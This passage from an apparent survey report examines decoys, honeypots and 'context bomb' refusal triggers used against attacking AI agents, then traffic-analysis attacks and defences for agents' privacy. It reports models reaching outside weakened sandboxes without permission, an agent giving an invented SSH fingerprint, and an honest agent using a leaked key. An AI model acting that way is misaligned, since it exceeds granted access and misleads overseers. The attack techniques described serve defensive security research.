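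The result is strong evidence against relying on planted text to stop current agents, but the study was not an exact replication. It used web applications instead of the original machines, and one fixed set of texts instead of a random draw from the best performers. It also compared the texts with the researchers' own system. For a honeytoken, one or two extra steps may be enough, because a single visit to a fake account can raise an alarm.

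Wang, Yu and Sun also found that fixed decoys did little to stop newer agents. They ran eight attack tools on recent Claude and DeepSeek models against an application with one real flaw and one decoy. The attacks succeeded in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and in 44 of 48 with a decoy that always gave the same reply. The fixed decoy made the attackers use more tokens and take longer, so it could still delay them.

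Decoys that respond to the intruder have done better. AgentSnare creates fake files and database records as the intruding agent looks for them, and keeps them consistent with what the agent has already seen. None of the 60 combinations tested led to a successful attack on the real application.

### What this protects

For the clinic, the main benefit is that an intruder may never reach the patient's record. The defence by Roh and colleagues, for example, uses decoys chosen to suit the application. Once a visitor touches one, software redirects all of that visitor's later requests to a copy of the service that contains a fake secret. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without the defence and in 5 of 40 with it. The researchers had developed the defence on those tasks, but on 20 new tasks ARTEX's successes also fell, from 15 to none.

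In about half of ARTEX's defended runs, its attack worked, but on the copy. The flaw was still there, and the real data stayed safe because the intruder was attacking the copy. Any real data the intruder obtained before the software identified it would still be exposed. In one run with Claude Opus 4.8, the real secret leaked this way.

These defences don't stop a trusted agent from leaking data it is allowed to read. The patient's assistant opens her record with her permission, so it doesn't need to break in or touch a decoy. If a hostile review then causes it to send the record to a stranger, the visit still looks ordinary and authorised from the clinic's server.

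The decoys may disrupt honest assistants, which read the same web pages as intruders. A comment meant to trigger a refusal could stop the patient's assistant from booking her appointment, and an address with hidden letters could lead the clinic to treat the assistant as an attacker. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues designed their payloads not to interfere with human users and tested them on attacking agents. A clinic that expects patients to send assistants would also need to test its decoys on them.

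## Whether decoys stop agents or only reveal them

The CHeaT experiments did not measure what decoys add once an administrator has hardened a service by fixing its known vulnerabilities. Raditio Ghifiardi, an independent researcher in Jakarta, tested this in November 2026. The resulting paper, *Optional Traps*, compares a vulnerable service with a hardened version and with a version that has a decoy where the vulnerability used to be.

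### Closing the leak, with and without a decoy

Ghifiardi built a mock service that holds invented records and exports them to anyone with a valid key. Its weakness was a debug page, meant for programmers, that displayed the real key. An LLM agent attacked three versions of the service:

- **Baseline.** The debug page shows the real key.
- **Hardened.** The debug page is gone, so the agent gets an error.
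- **Defended.** The debug page shows a fake key. If a client uses it, a gateway that checks every request refuses that client for 15 minutes.

The agent ran on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. Its instructions told it where to look for a key and where to export the records, so the test measured how well it exploited a known weakness, not whether it could find one. It attacked each version 20 times, with at most eight requests and 90 seconds per session.

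| Version | Sessions in which the agent exported real records | Sessions in which the gateway revoked its access |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Defended | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the one defended session without a revocation, the agent read the fake key but submitted some other string, which the service rejected.

The sessions formed 20 matched sets, so Ghifiardi could compare them in pairs. The agent succeeded in every baseline session and in none of the matching defended ones. If the defence made no difference, the chance of all 20 pairs differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about two in a million. The hardened and defended versions had the same outcome in all 20 pairs.

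Ghifiardi concludes that all the prevention came from closing the leak and that the decoy added detection. Detection is useful because an intruder who meets only an error can keep looking for another weakness unnoticed.

However, the decoy could not have prevented any thefts in this comparison, because hardening had already reduced them to zero and neither protected version exposed the real key. The result therefore applies to a weakness that the defender has found and fixed. It does not show whether decoys help while other weaknesses remain open, as they usually do on a real network.

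The study is also small. Twenty sessions without a theft are compatible with a true theft rate of up to 16.1%. All the experiments used one mock service and two small models, of 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters. A stronger model could not read a key from a page that no longer exists, but it might find another way in, or might distrust the fake key more often than this one did.

### Decoys beside a working route

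Ghifiardi put the fake key on the debug page because an earlier arrangement had failed. In that exploratory test, the debug page still leaked the real key, and the decoys were elsewhere on the service. They included a backup file containing a fake key, and an outdated internal interface, which the service advertised in files visitors often read. In one version, the interface also returned endless links to more pages.

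An agent running on the 9.7-billion-parameter model ignored all the decoys. With both kinds, it read the real key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi argues that decoys usually depend on an intruder who explores, and an agent that already has a working route to its goal has no reason to explore. There was only one session for each arrangement, so the result shows that an agent can ignore decoys, but not how often agents do.

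Larger tests also show that such decoys leave much of the danger in place. Roh and colleagues report that AgentTrap's fixed decoys barely reduced successful attacks, and that even decoys that varied their replies lowered the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

A decoy works better when the agent has to pass through it, as with the decoy services that Pasquini and colleagues built. But a defender has to find a leak before replacing it with a decoy. For weaknesses nobody has found, the defender has to guess where an intruder will look.

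Thinkst, which sells decoy devices called Canaries, reports much better results. Its *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) introduces Agent Provocateur, a fake web service for internal networks. When an agent contacts it, the service offers to help with the agent's objectives, then asks questions such as what the agent plans to do next and which username it is running under. Thinkst says agents on its internal test networks trip over these decoys "100% of the time", across many open and leading commercial models.

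This claim comes from the vendor, Thinkst, which doesn't report the number of runs, the models tested or the agents' tasks. The claim is also only about detection, so an agent could trigger the alarm and still steal the records. It may be compatible with Ghifiardi's result, because an agent that surveys a whole network will probably contact every server on it, while Ghifiardi's agent had one service to attack and soon found the key. Thinkst recommends leaving files on shared drives that point to Agent Provocateur, which makes agents more likely to encounter it.

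The agents' answers are less reliable than the alarm. One agent gave Thinkst an invented fingerprint for its SSH key. The reply still showed that an agent was active on the network, but the fingerprint would have misled a defender who used it to trace the attacker.

### Warnings that make a model stop

Another company, Tracebit, tried to make the decoy itself stop the attack. Its July 2026 report, *Context Bombs*, describes a short text that triggers a model's safety training. The defender stores this text as the value of a fake secret in a cloud account. When an intruding agent reads the secret, the defender gets an alert, and the model or its provider may refuse to continue.

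CHeaT also includes a technique that triggers refusals. Tracebit added a search for texts that still work mid-attack, when the model's context already holds tens of thousands of tokens. Most texts that stopped a model in a short prompt failed there. Passages on dangerous biology worked best against leading Western models, and politically sensitive topics worked best against Chinese models served by Chinese companies.

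The company tested five models in an imitation corporate AWS account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Each agent started with a low-privilege key and instructions to do as much as it could without destroying anything. Some runs used the account without decoys, and the others used the same account with one context bomb added. The test comprised 152 runs, or about 15 for each model in each condition.

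| What the agent achieved | No decoys | One context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the decoy and in none with it. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of full compromise with a lasting foothold similarly fell from 60% to zero. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected and still completed at least one attack path in 22% of runs. Every agent that completed an attack path in the account with the decoy also set off an alert.

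These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but the differences are too large to be chance. They also go beyond what Ghifiardi could test, because the account's weaknesses stayed open in both conditions. The study did not include a harmless decoy or an account with the weaknesses fixed for comparison.

A context bomb also depends on safety training that the attacker may be able to remove. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, notes that the method works only against models with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run models without them. Thinkst, which offers similar triggers in its own decoys, calls them "cute" but doubts they will last, for the same reason. Tracebit had not tested models with their guardrails removed.

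Tracebit's next study, *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026), relied less on refusals. It widened the term "context bomb" to cover nine kinds of trap, such as encrypted files that take real effort to crack and a recovery service that keeps the agent waiting. Tracebit ran 773 tests on seven models, with about ten runs for each combination of model and arrangement and a two-hour limit per run. It left out runs that ended in a refusal, so the results show the effect of deception alone.

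The baseline account contained ordinary decoys, and agents still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. This fits Ghifiardi's finding that a decoy beside a working route does not stop an agent. With all nine traps added, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs.

The average combines very different results across models. With all the traps in place, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached no objective in 40 runs. GLM reached an objective in 2 of 10 runs, Opus in 3 of 10, and OpenAI's Astra in 8 of 10. Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive and expects its techniques to end up in training data.

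Traps that fail to stop an agent can still delay it. Astra's average run lengthened from 9 minutes to 81, although this includes time after it reached an objective. With the encrypted files, GLM reached its first objective after 31 minutes instead of 4, but it reached one in all ten runs with or without them. Five minutes into the attack, agents had reached an objective in 41 of the 71 baseline runs and in none of the 70 runs with all the traps. The delay helps only if somebody responds to the alert in time.

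The October report also has an inconsistency. A sales graphic shows the baseline attacks as undetected, but according to the description of the method, that account contained ordinary decoys. The inconsistency does not affect the comparison of completed objectives, but it makes the graphic poor evidence that the new traps improve detection.

### Agents that recognise honeypots

A decoy can also fail because the agent recognises it. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on how attackers recognise honeypots. A common giveaway is that the honeypot behaves differently from the machine it is meant to imitate. Another is default content, because many defenders install an open-source honeypot without changing its settings. One study cited in the survey found more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet using just 20 signatures.

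Language models can generate more varied and believable replies than a script can. Bridges and colleagues argue that this will not hide a honeypot from an intelligent attacker, because some of the evidence is in the network and the machine, not the text. They think honeypots run by language models are better suited to automated agents than to skilled people, who recognise them, or simple scripts, which don't justify the cost.

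A test of whether agents recognise honeypots needs a real service as a control, because an agent that calls every server a honeypot would never miss one. *Honeyval* (2026) also has its agents examine a genuine version of each application, which shows how often they mistake a real service for a fake. Its LLM-run honeypots largely fooled the agents and kept most of them busy for longer than a rule-based honeypot did, usually at a lower running cost than the attacker's.

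Cordeiro and colleagues found a high recognition rate only when the agents' prompt described the known signs of a honeypot, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

An agent that recognises one decoy may still be fooled by another. Roh and colleagues told their attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but the attack framework ARTEX still reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it had correctly labelled some other item a decoy. In one case, it rejected a leaked administrator password because the login failed, then reported a fake key from the same file as real. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

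Defenders can also exploit an agent's suspicion of traps. One of Tracebit's October traps was a fake security report that labelled the account's real targets as canaries. With only this report in place, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. Some agents stopped early and left exploitable targets alone. A new employee or an honest maintenance agent might also believe the report, so the defender would need a reliable record of which resources are real.

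### When an honest agent takes the bait

Security teams trust decoy alarms because a legitimate user has no reason to touch a decoy, but that reasoning is weaker when the legitimate user is an LLM agent. In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, five attacking agents and one legitimate agent used the mock service at the same time, all running on the 4-billion-parameter model. The legitimate agent had a valid key in its prompt, but it opened the debug page, chose the "leaked" key over its own, and lost its access.

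This happened in one session with a small model, which is too little to estimate how often it happens. In a later session with the 9.7-billion-parameter model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key and did not use it. An alarm triggered by using a decoy would have caught only the first agent, while one triggered by reading a decoy, as Tracebit's is, would have caught both.

Much larger tests by Anthropic suggest that capable models also try to access things outside their assigned limits. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside each sandbox would have helped the model finish. 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that the tests covered 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait included files,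 credentials and simulated internet services. The instructions could stress urgency, but they never told or allowed the model to leave the sandbox.

Recent models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without reasonable justification in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the older Claude Mythos 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a change in the same direction when Anthropic released the new model in November.

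Anthropic designed these scenarios to be tempting and ran the models without the safeguards in its products, so the percentages don't measure how often agents do this in ordinary use. The bait was also not a honeytoken on somebody else's server. But the agents had legitimate tasks, and no attacker was involved. If the clinic left a fake key where a patient's assistant could find it, an assistant stuck on a failed login might try it.

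Even a low rate of such mistakes can swamp the real alarms, because honest visits greatly outnumber attacks. Let π be the share of sessions that come from intruders, *d* the chance that an intruder uses the decoy, and *f* the chance that an honest agent does. The share of alarms that point to a real intruder is:

Pr(intruder | alarm) = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose one session in 1,000 comes from an intruder, and *d* is 0.95, as in Ghifiardi's defended sessions. If 1% of honest agents use the decoy, only about 9% of alarms are real, but if 0.01% do, the share rises to about 90%. The clinic would therefore need to measure *f* with the kinds of assistant its patients use, and again as those assistants change.

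Operators of honest agents can also lower *f*. In Anthropic's tests, a system prompt that described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report when it lacked access, cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. For the booking assistant, the equivalent would be an instruction to use only the credentials it was given and to report a failed login to the user.

### Revoking access without locking out patients

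Waiting for a person to judge each alarm would avoid some mistakes, but agents move quickly. Tracebit's *Context bombs*, a company newsletter, states that attacking agents took their first critical action after 14 minutes on average, which left defenders about 8 minutes to respond. A small clinic is unlikely to have someone watching for alerts overnight, so software has to respond first.

Ghifiardi tested how fast and how precise such a response can be. On Google Cloud, a client tried to log in to OpenCanary, an open-source decoy server. The decoy alerted the gateway, which refused that client's requests even though the client held a valid key. The first refusal came at most 303 milliseconds after the login attempt began. A legitimate client on the same service completed all 100 of its requests.

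The gateway accepted alerts only from the verified decoy server and rejected any that were forged, repeated or more than 30 seconds old. Without these checks, an attacker could send false alerts to cut off honest users. The timing comes from one run on a test system, so it shows that a fast response is possible but not how fast it would usually be.

In the session with the larger model, the gateway revoked access for three of the five attacking agents 39 to 59 seconds after they read the fake key. It refused 58 of their later requests, while the other agents kept their access. None of the attackers exported any records, but the gateway alone does not explain this, because all 90 of their export requests went to an address that did not exist.

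Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with something narrow and reversible, such as the 15-minute block. The block gives staff time to read the log and decide whether to block the client for longer. If the alarm is false, the patient's assistant only has to wait 15 minutes before trying again to book an appointment. A permanent ban would do little more against an intruder during those 15 minutes, but it would lock an honest patient out until someone at the clinic noticed the mistake.

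If nobody checks the log, an intruder can come back once a short block expires, so the gateway should at least renew the block after each new alarm. An intruder may also return under another identity. Blocking by network address can affect the wrong people, because many users can share one address. If a company runs thousands of patients' assistants from the same few addresses, one assistant that sets off an alarm by mistake could get the rest blocked. Tying the block to a logged-in session would avoid this.

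Redirecting a suspected agent is harder to undo than refusing it. Roh and colleagues' router, for example, never returns a visitor from the copy of the application to the real one. If it redirected the booking assistant by mistake, the assistant could book an appointment in the copy and tell the patient it had succeeded, and the patient would arrive at a clinic that had no record of the appointment. An assistant that is refused can at least report the problem.

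Roh and colleagues checked for this kind of error with a program that browsed the applications as an ordinary visitor would. In 117 runs, the router never redirected the program and classed it as suspicious only twice, both times because an application had broken links. But the program only followed links, whereas a booking assistant might also log in, search or upload something. The researchers advise operators to keep a way to release visitors from the copy.

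They also did not compare redirection with blocking. Their router confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after a median of five or six requests, and refusing all later requests might have protected the real application just as well. Redirection also lets the defender watch the attack, which may be more useful to a large security team than to a clinic.

A context bomb does not give the defender that choice of response, because it acts on any susceptible model that reads it, before anyone has judged whether the reader is an intruder. Tracebit suggests using texts aimed at models that the defender's own staff do not use, and argues that a legitimate agent usually reads the one secret it needs, while an attacker lists them all. Tracebit now also sells a dashboard that shows how a customer's own agents interact with its decoys. A clinic cannot choose which model a patient's assistant runs on, so it would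 have to keep context bombs out of the pages and files that patients' assistants can reach.

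## Hiding an agent's traffic from network observers

The companies that carry the booking assistant's traffic can infer the pregnancy from the sites it visits. To cloak its behaviour from them, the assistant can add misleading traffic, avoid the most revealing websites, disguise the size and timing of its messages, or send everything through somebody else's server.

### What an internet provider can see

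Encryption hides page contents, search terms and full web addresses, but it usually leaves domain names readable. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), often without encryption. It then normally sends the domain name again, also unencrypted, at the start of the secure connection. An internet provider, an office network or a café's Wi-Fi operator can see these names and how much data moves in each direction.

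How much a user's internet provider can learn from an agent's traffic depends on where the browser runs. If it runs on the user's own computer, the provider sees every domain the agent visits. If it runs on an AI company's servers, the provider sees only her connection to that company, but the company sees everything the agent does. A user who runs an agent at home to keep her data away from AI companies therefore exposes more to her internet provider.

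### Reconstructing a request from a list of domains

Jeong and colleagues tested how much an observer can learn from the domains alone. They gave GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, 163 questions from three public collections, on subjects such as health, travel and education. It visited an average of 65 to 78 domains per question, depending on the collection. They kept 20 questions from each collection for testing.

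The attack needs no special training. The attacker runs a similar agent on invented questions and records which domains it visits. The attacker then shows a language model five examples, each pairing a list of domains with the question that produced it, and asks the model to guess the question behind a new list. One example pairs a list that includes UNICEF and a US medical library with a question about how babies develop in East Asia.

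An attacker's guess at a request can be worded differently from the original and still expose the user. Jeong and colleagues therefore had a model break each request into a goal, a type of source and a subject, such as "compare", "visa process" and "Italy". GPT-4 then rated how closely each guess matched the original on several scales from 0 to 1. When the attacker used GPT-4o, the guesses scored 0.770 for functional similarity (whether the two requests have the same purpose), 0.735 for the type of source and 0.520 for the subject. A separate grader judged whether the guess would lead an agent to do essentially the same task, and its scores averaged 0.415.

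The attacker thus learned what kind of help the user wanted more reliably than the exact subject. For the booking assistant, the subject is the private information. The scores do not measure the share of requests recovered. Functional similarity was still 0.345 when the attacker saw only 2% of the domains, so a defence can be working well even when the score is far above zero.

AutoGen and Browser-Use, two other open-source agents, explored less and leaked less, with functional similarity of 0.565 and 0.540 on the same questions. Hiding a random 40% of the domains gave little protection, as GPT Researcher still scored 0.765. Adding the timing of the visits did not consistently help the attacker. Full web addresses would have helped much more, raising the task grader's score from 0.415 to 0.600.

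### Inferring traits from a week of browsing

An observer who watches the same household for longer can build a profile. Jeong and colleagues tested this with fictional people, each described by 32 traits, such as age, religion, income and personality. GPT-4o wrote 21 to 35 requests for each person, spread over seven sessions to imitate a week of use. The requests mentioned or hinted at five chosen traits. AutoGen carried them out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to guess all 32 traits from the domains.

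The researchers counted a trait as inferred with high accuracy if the guess scored above 0.7 for similarity to the truth. For most of the 35 people in the test, 12 to 14 of the 32 traits met this threshold, and the maximum was 19. With only three sessions, the number was 6 to 10 for most people. The five chosen traits were easier to infer, but many of the others still scored above 0.5.

Two of the highest scores, 0.98 for health insurance and 0.90 for veteran status, are less alarming than they look because an attacker who guessed "insured" and "not a veteran" for every American would also be right most of the time. Jeong and colleagues do not report how well such guesses would do.

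### Running decoy requests

Their main defence hides the real request among false ones. It resembles TrackMeNot, a tool that conceals a person's web searches among automatic ones, which Helen Nissenbaum, the author of contextual integrity, developed with Daniel Howe. For the booking assistant, it would work like this:

1. A language model reads the real request, for a physiotherapist who treats pregnant patients, and writes decoys in the same general area. One might ask for exercises after a knee operation.
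2. Optionally, the software keeps a running estimate of the user's traits and picks a fictional persona that conflicts with them, for instance in religion or politics. The decoys then fit that persona.
3. The agent carries out the real request and the decoys at the same time. The user receives only the real answer, while the network sees all the visits.

The researchers mixed the real and decoy domains in two ways. In one, they inserted the real visits at random points among the decoy visits but kept the real ones in their original order. In the other, which they describe as a stronger defence, they shuffled all the domains. The table shows the attacker's scores.

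| Decoys per request | Purpose, order kept | Purpose, shuffled | Subject, order kept | Subject, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | – | 0.520 | – |
| One | 0.610 | 0.725 | 0.420 | 0.510 |
| Three | 0.645 | 0.685 | 0.420 | 0.455 |
| Five | 0.565 | 0.650 | 0.395 | 0.465 |

One decoy produced most of the benefit. Three hid the purpose slightly less well than one, but with only 20 test questions, a difference that small may be due to chance. Shuffling weakened the defence at every number of decoys, and with one decoy it left the subject almost as exposed as with no defence. Jeong and colleagues don't explain why, and until someone does, developers should not assume that adding disorder improves privacy.

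The paper's abstract gives an average reduction of 29% in the attack's effectiveness, which matches the average fall across all six scores with five unshuffled decoys. The task grader's score raised that average by falling 58%, while the other five fell by 20% to 27%.

Decoys protected some traits much more than others. With one decoy from a conflicting persona for each real request, the attacker's score fell by 24.3% for work-related traits, 8.1% for demographic traits and 4.2% for psychological traits, but did not change for habits and lifestyle. The paper reports the underlying figures as medians, but they don't match the medians it gives elsewhere for the undefended attack, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

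Each decoy is a complete extra run of the agent. With five decoys, an agent that normally visits 70 domains would visit around 420 and use roughly six times as much computation. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge the added delay and traffic but measured them only in part. Decoys could also endanger the user if a state is watching, since a false interest in a banned party could be as dangerous as a real one.

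### An attacker who expects decoys

Jeong and colleagues do not report a test against an attacker trained on decoys. This is the most serious gap in their evidence, because an attacker could easily run the same decoy generator, collect mixed lists of domains and use them as examples. The attacker could also ask its model to sort each list into several requests instead of guessing a single one.

Suppose the attacker separates the requests perfectly but has no clue which one is real. With *k* decoys, its chance of picking the right one is:

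Pr(correct) = 1/(*k* + 1)

This gives 1/2 with one decoy and 1/6 with five. In practice, the attacker would often have clues. A real interest tends to return from day to day while fresh decoys change, so an intersection attack like the one on decoy passwords could expose the real interest. Decoys from a fixed persona should resist this better, because their false interests also return.

Even a one-in-six chance may be too high for some secrets. For example, a company that sells pram advertisements would pay for a list of households in which one in six is expecting a baby. Because the decoys stay close to the real subject, they may hide which health problem the user has without hiding that she has one.

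### Avoiding revealing sites

The agent can avoid a revealing visit instead of hiding it. Jeong and colleagues suggest that it use large general sites, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, or answer from the model's own knowledge. A provider that sees a visit to Wikipedia learns very little, because every article has the same domain name.

To estimate the downside for the user, the researchers compared the attacker's success with the quality of the agent's reports as the share of visible domains fell. A language model graded each report's usefulness from 1 to 10.

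| Visible domains | Usefulness of the report | Functional similarity of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.55 | 0.770 |
| 40% | 8.50 | 0.765 |
| 20% | 8.60 | 0.725 |
| 10% | 8.54 | 0.610 |
| 5% | 8.32 | 0.530 |
| 2% | 7.65 | 0.345 |

With 10% of the domains, about seven sites, the reports were as useful as with all of them, and the attacker was no better at inferring purpose than it was against one decoy. If the agent can actually skip the other 90%, this defence is much more attractive than decoys, because it reduces traffic while decoys multiply it. The result also suggests research agents visit many sites for little benefit.

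However, the experiment varied how many domains were visible, not which ones, so it does not directly test the defence of replacing revealing sites with general ones. The paper also does not explain how the agent produced the reports at each level. A model that already knew the answers could have written good reports from very few sources, but prior knowledge would help much less with a question about this week's appointments.

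Restricting sources would help hide the booking assistant's background reading, because it could learn about back pain in pregnancy from a general encyclopedia instead of midwifery sites. But it has to visit the clinic's site to book, and if the clinic treats only pregnant patients, the domain name alone reveals the pregnancy.

### Recognising a hosted agent from its traffic

When the agent runs on a company's servers, the user's internet provider sees only encrypted packets travelling between the user and that company. The timing and volume of those packets can still reveal what the agent is doing. For example, an agent that draws pictures sends a short text, pauses while it generates the image and then sends a large burst of data.

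Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built AgentPrint to recognise traffic patterns. They recorded 7,311 conversations with 50 popular GPTs, specialised versions of ChatGPT that people publish in OpenAI's store. They divided each conversation into 1,800 time slots and counted the packets and bytes sent in each direction in every slot. A neural network then learned to identify the GPT from these counts.

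AgentPrint identified which GPT a user was using with an F1 score of 0.866 when she was known to be using one of the 50 GPTs, and 0.848 when she might be using another. For both scores, it used traffic to ChatGPT and traffic from other sites that her browser loaded because of the conversation. With only the ChatGPT traffic, the first score was 0.824. Identifying the agent can be enough to reveal private information, since a woman who consults a pregnancy adviser every evening is probably pregnant.

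Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer people's occupations from the set of agents they use. For 49 real participants, the attacker's top three guesses from 12 occupational groups included the right one 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses. The researchers asked participants which agents they preferred and simulated the mistakes AgentPrint would make, rather than monitoring their traffic, so this figure estimates what a complete attack could achieve.

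An office could use similar methods on its network to find out which agents its staff use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that the office must capture the traffic and train a separate model for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability and does not show which program or person was responsible for the traffic.

### Recognising the subject of a conversation

Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not their length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship as:

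size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + *C*

where *C* is a small constant. The sizes of successive packets therefore follow the lengths of successive pieces of text. In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky, who later built CHeaT, used such lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*.

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They asked 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each question 100 times, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions. Their classifiers used only packet sizes and timing. The researchers measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for random guessing in this test. The best classifier exceeded 97%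 on 17 of the 28 models.

Nearly half the conversations in McDonald and Bar Or's data were about money laundering, but a real observer would face far more unrelated ones. They project that with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic, an attacker could find 20% of the target conversations on 17 models with no false alarms, though they advise caution with this extrapolation. The attack looks for a topic chosen in advance, so it would suit a government searching for dissidents better than someone curious about one user.

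Methods that speed up a model can also leak information. In speculative decoding, the system drafts several tokens at once and the main model accepts some or all of them, so the number of tokens sent at each step depends on the text. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier, 2026) describes research that used this pattern to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, with over 75% accuracy on all four methods tested. Accuracy on one method dropped to 24% at a setting that makes the output more random.

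### Padding, batching and extra packets

A model's provider can change the traffic so that it reveals less to observers. McDonald and Bar Or tested three methods on GPT-4o-mini, which was highly vulnerable to the attack and hard to protect. Padding adds a random amount of meaningless text to each message, batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection mixes fake packets with the real ones.

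| Countermeasure | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages (increase not measured) |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger chunks |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

Batching worked much better in simulations on most of the other models. However, Claude 3 Haiku already sent about six tokens at a time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 18, and an attacker was still projected to find 5% of the target conversations on either service without false alarms. The effect of injection also varied widely between models. It cut the score of a size-based attack on DeepSeek-R1 from 87.8% to 70.8% but did not help Gemini 1.5 Flash at all.

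McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical for now, even though it lowers the score only slightly. An observer who must find one conversation in 10,000 needs an extremely accurate classifier, so a modest loss of accuracy can produce many false alarms. They warn that better attacks could change this, and their own attack kept improving with more training data. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their results. Some other providers declined or did not reply.

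Padding is less promising for agents, because the timing and order of their messages can still reveal the type of task. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded the encrypted traffic between teams of agents and their model during ten types of task, such as coding, contract analysis and medical reasoning. A classifier identified the type of task from this traffic about 86% of the time. They then removed every measurement based on packet size or data volume, which roughly imitates perfect padding. The classifier was still right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, because it could use the pauses, bursts and order of messages.

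Pouryousef and colleagues also tried two simple changes that don't affect the network. Wrapping the user's prompt in extra instructions lowered a classifier's accuracy in identifying which model had answered, from 93.2% to 69.5%. Varying the randomness of the model's output lowered it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. These tests did not measure whether the changes hide the subject of a request. The classifier had learned from unaltered traffic, so an attacker who trained on altered traffic might recover some of the lost accuracy.

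To hide the timing of its traffic as well, a provider would have to send packets of equal size at a constant rate, even when the model is producing no output. McDonald and Bar Or describe this as strong protection that adds a lot of bandwidth and delay. Zhang and colleagues recommend dummy packets, batching and traffic shaping for agents, but consider a full evaluation of the trade-offs an open problem.

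### VPNs and anonymity networks

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts all the user's traffic and sends it to the VPN company's server, which passes it on to the websites. The user's internet provider sees one connection to the VPN and the amount and timing of the data, but no domains. The VPN company sees the domains instead, along with the user's IP address, so the user has to trust that the company does not record or sell what it sees. Jeong and colleagues include VPN providers among the possible attackers.

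An anonymity network such as Tor divides this knowledge by sending the traffic through a chain of relays run by different people. The operator of the first relay can see the user's address but not which website she wants, and the operator of the last can see the website but not her address. She doesn't have to trust any single operator, but someone watching both ends of the chain may be able to match the traffic by its timing.

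Encrypted DNS and encrypted connection set-up are weaker options. They hide the domain name but not the site's IP address, which can identify a clinic that has its own server. An address shared by thousands of sites reveals much less.

| Protection | What the internet provider still sees | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted DNS and connection set-up | Numerical addresses, timing and sizes | The DNS service, which sees the domains |
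| VPN | One connection to the VPN, with timing and sizes | The VPN company, which sees her address and the domains |
| Tor | One connection to Tor, with timing and sizes | That nobody watches or controls both ends of the chain |

Jeong and colleagues conclude that network-level protection of this kind is the only robust safeguard. This fits how their attack works, since an observer without a list of domains has nothing to give the language model. But they assumed in their experiments that the user had none of these protections, so they did not measure how much an observer could still learn from the timing and size of the traffic.

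In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) had LLM agents browse ten popular websites, including Amazon, YouTube and LinkedIn, in the style of 15 personas such as a price-sensitive shopper or a cautious older user. A classifier given only the sizes, directions and timing of 1,000 consecutive packets identified the website about 93% of the time and the persona about 84% of the time. With a tenth as much training data, accuracy on personas fell to 55%, but agents make such data easy to produce.

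Song and colleagues present this as a threat to people who use VPNs or Tor. Their evidence is indirect, because the traffic they describe came from an ordinary browser and each sample came from a single connection. A VPN merges all the user's connections into one stream, including those from any phone or television that also uses it, so an observer would first have to separate them. The classifier also had only ten websites to choose from. The study shows that packet sizes and timing carry information about an agent's behaviour, but it does not show how much of that information an observer could still recover from VPN traffic.

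For the booking assistant, a trustworthy VPN would hide the list of midwifery sites and clinics, which is the biggest leak, without the extra runs that decoys need. The clinic could still learn about her from the assistant's clicks on its website.

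## Hiding an agent's choices and identity from websites

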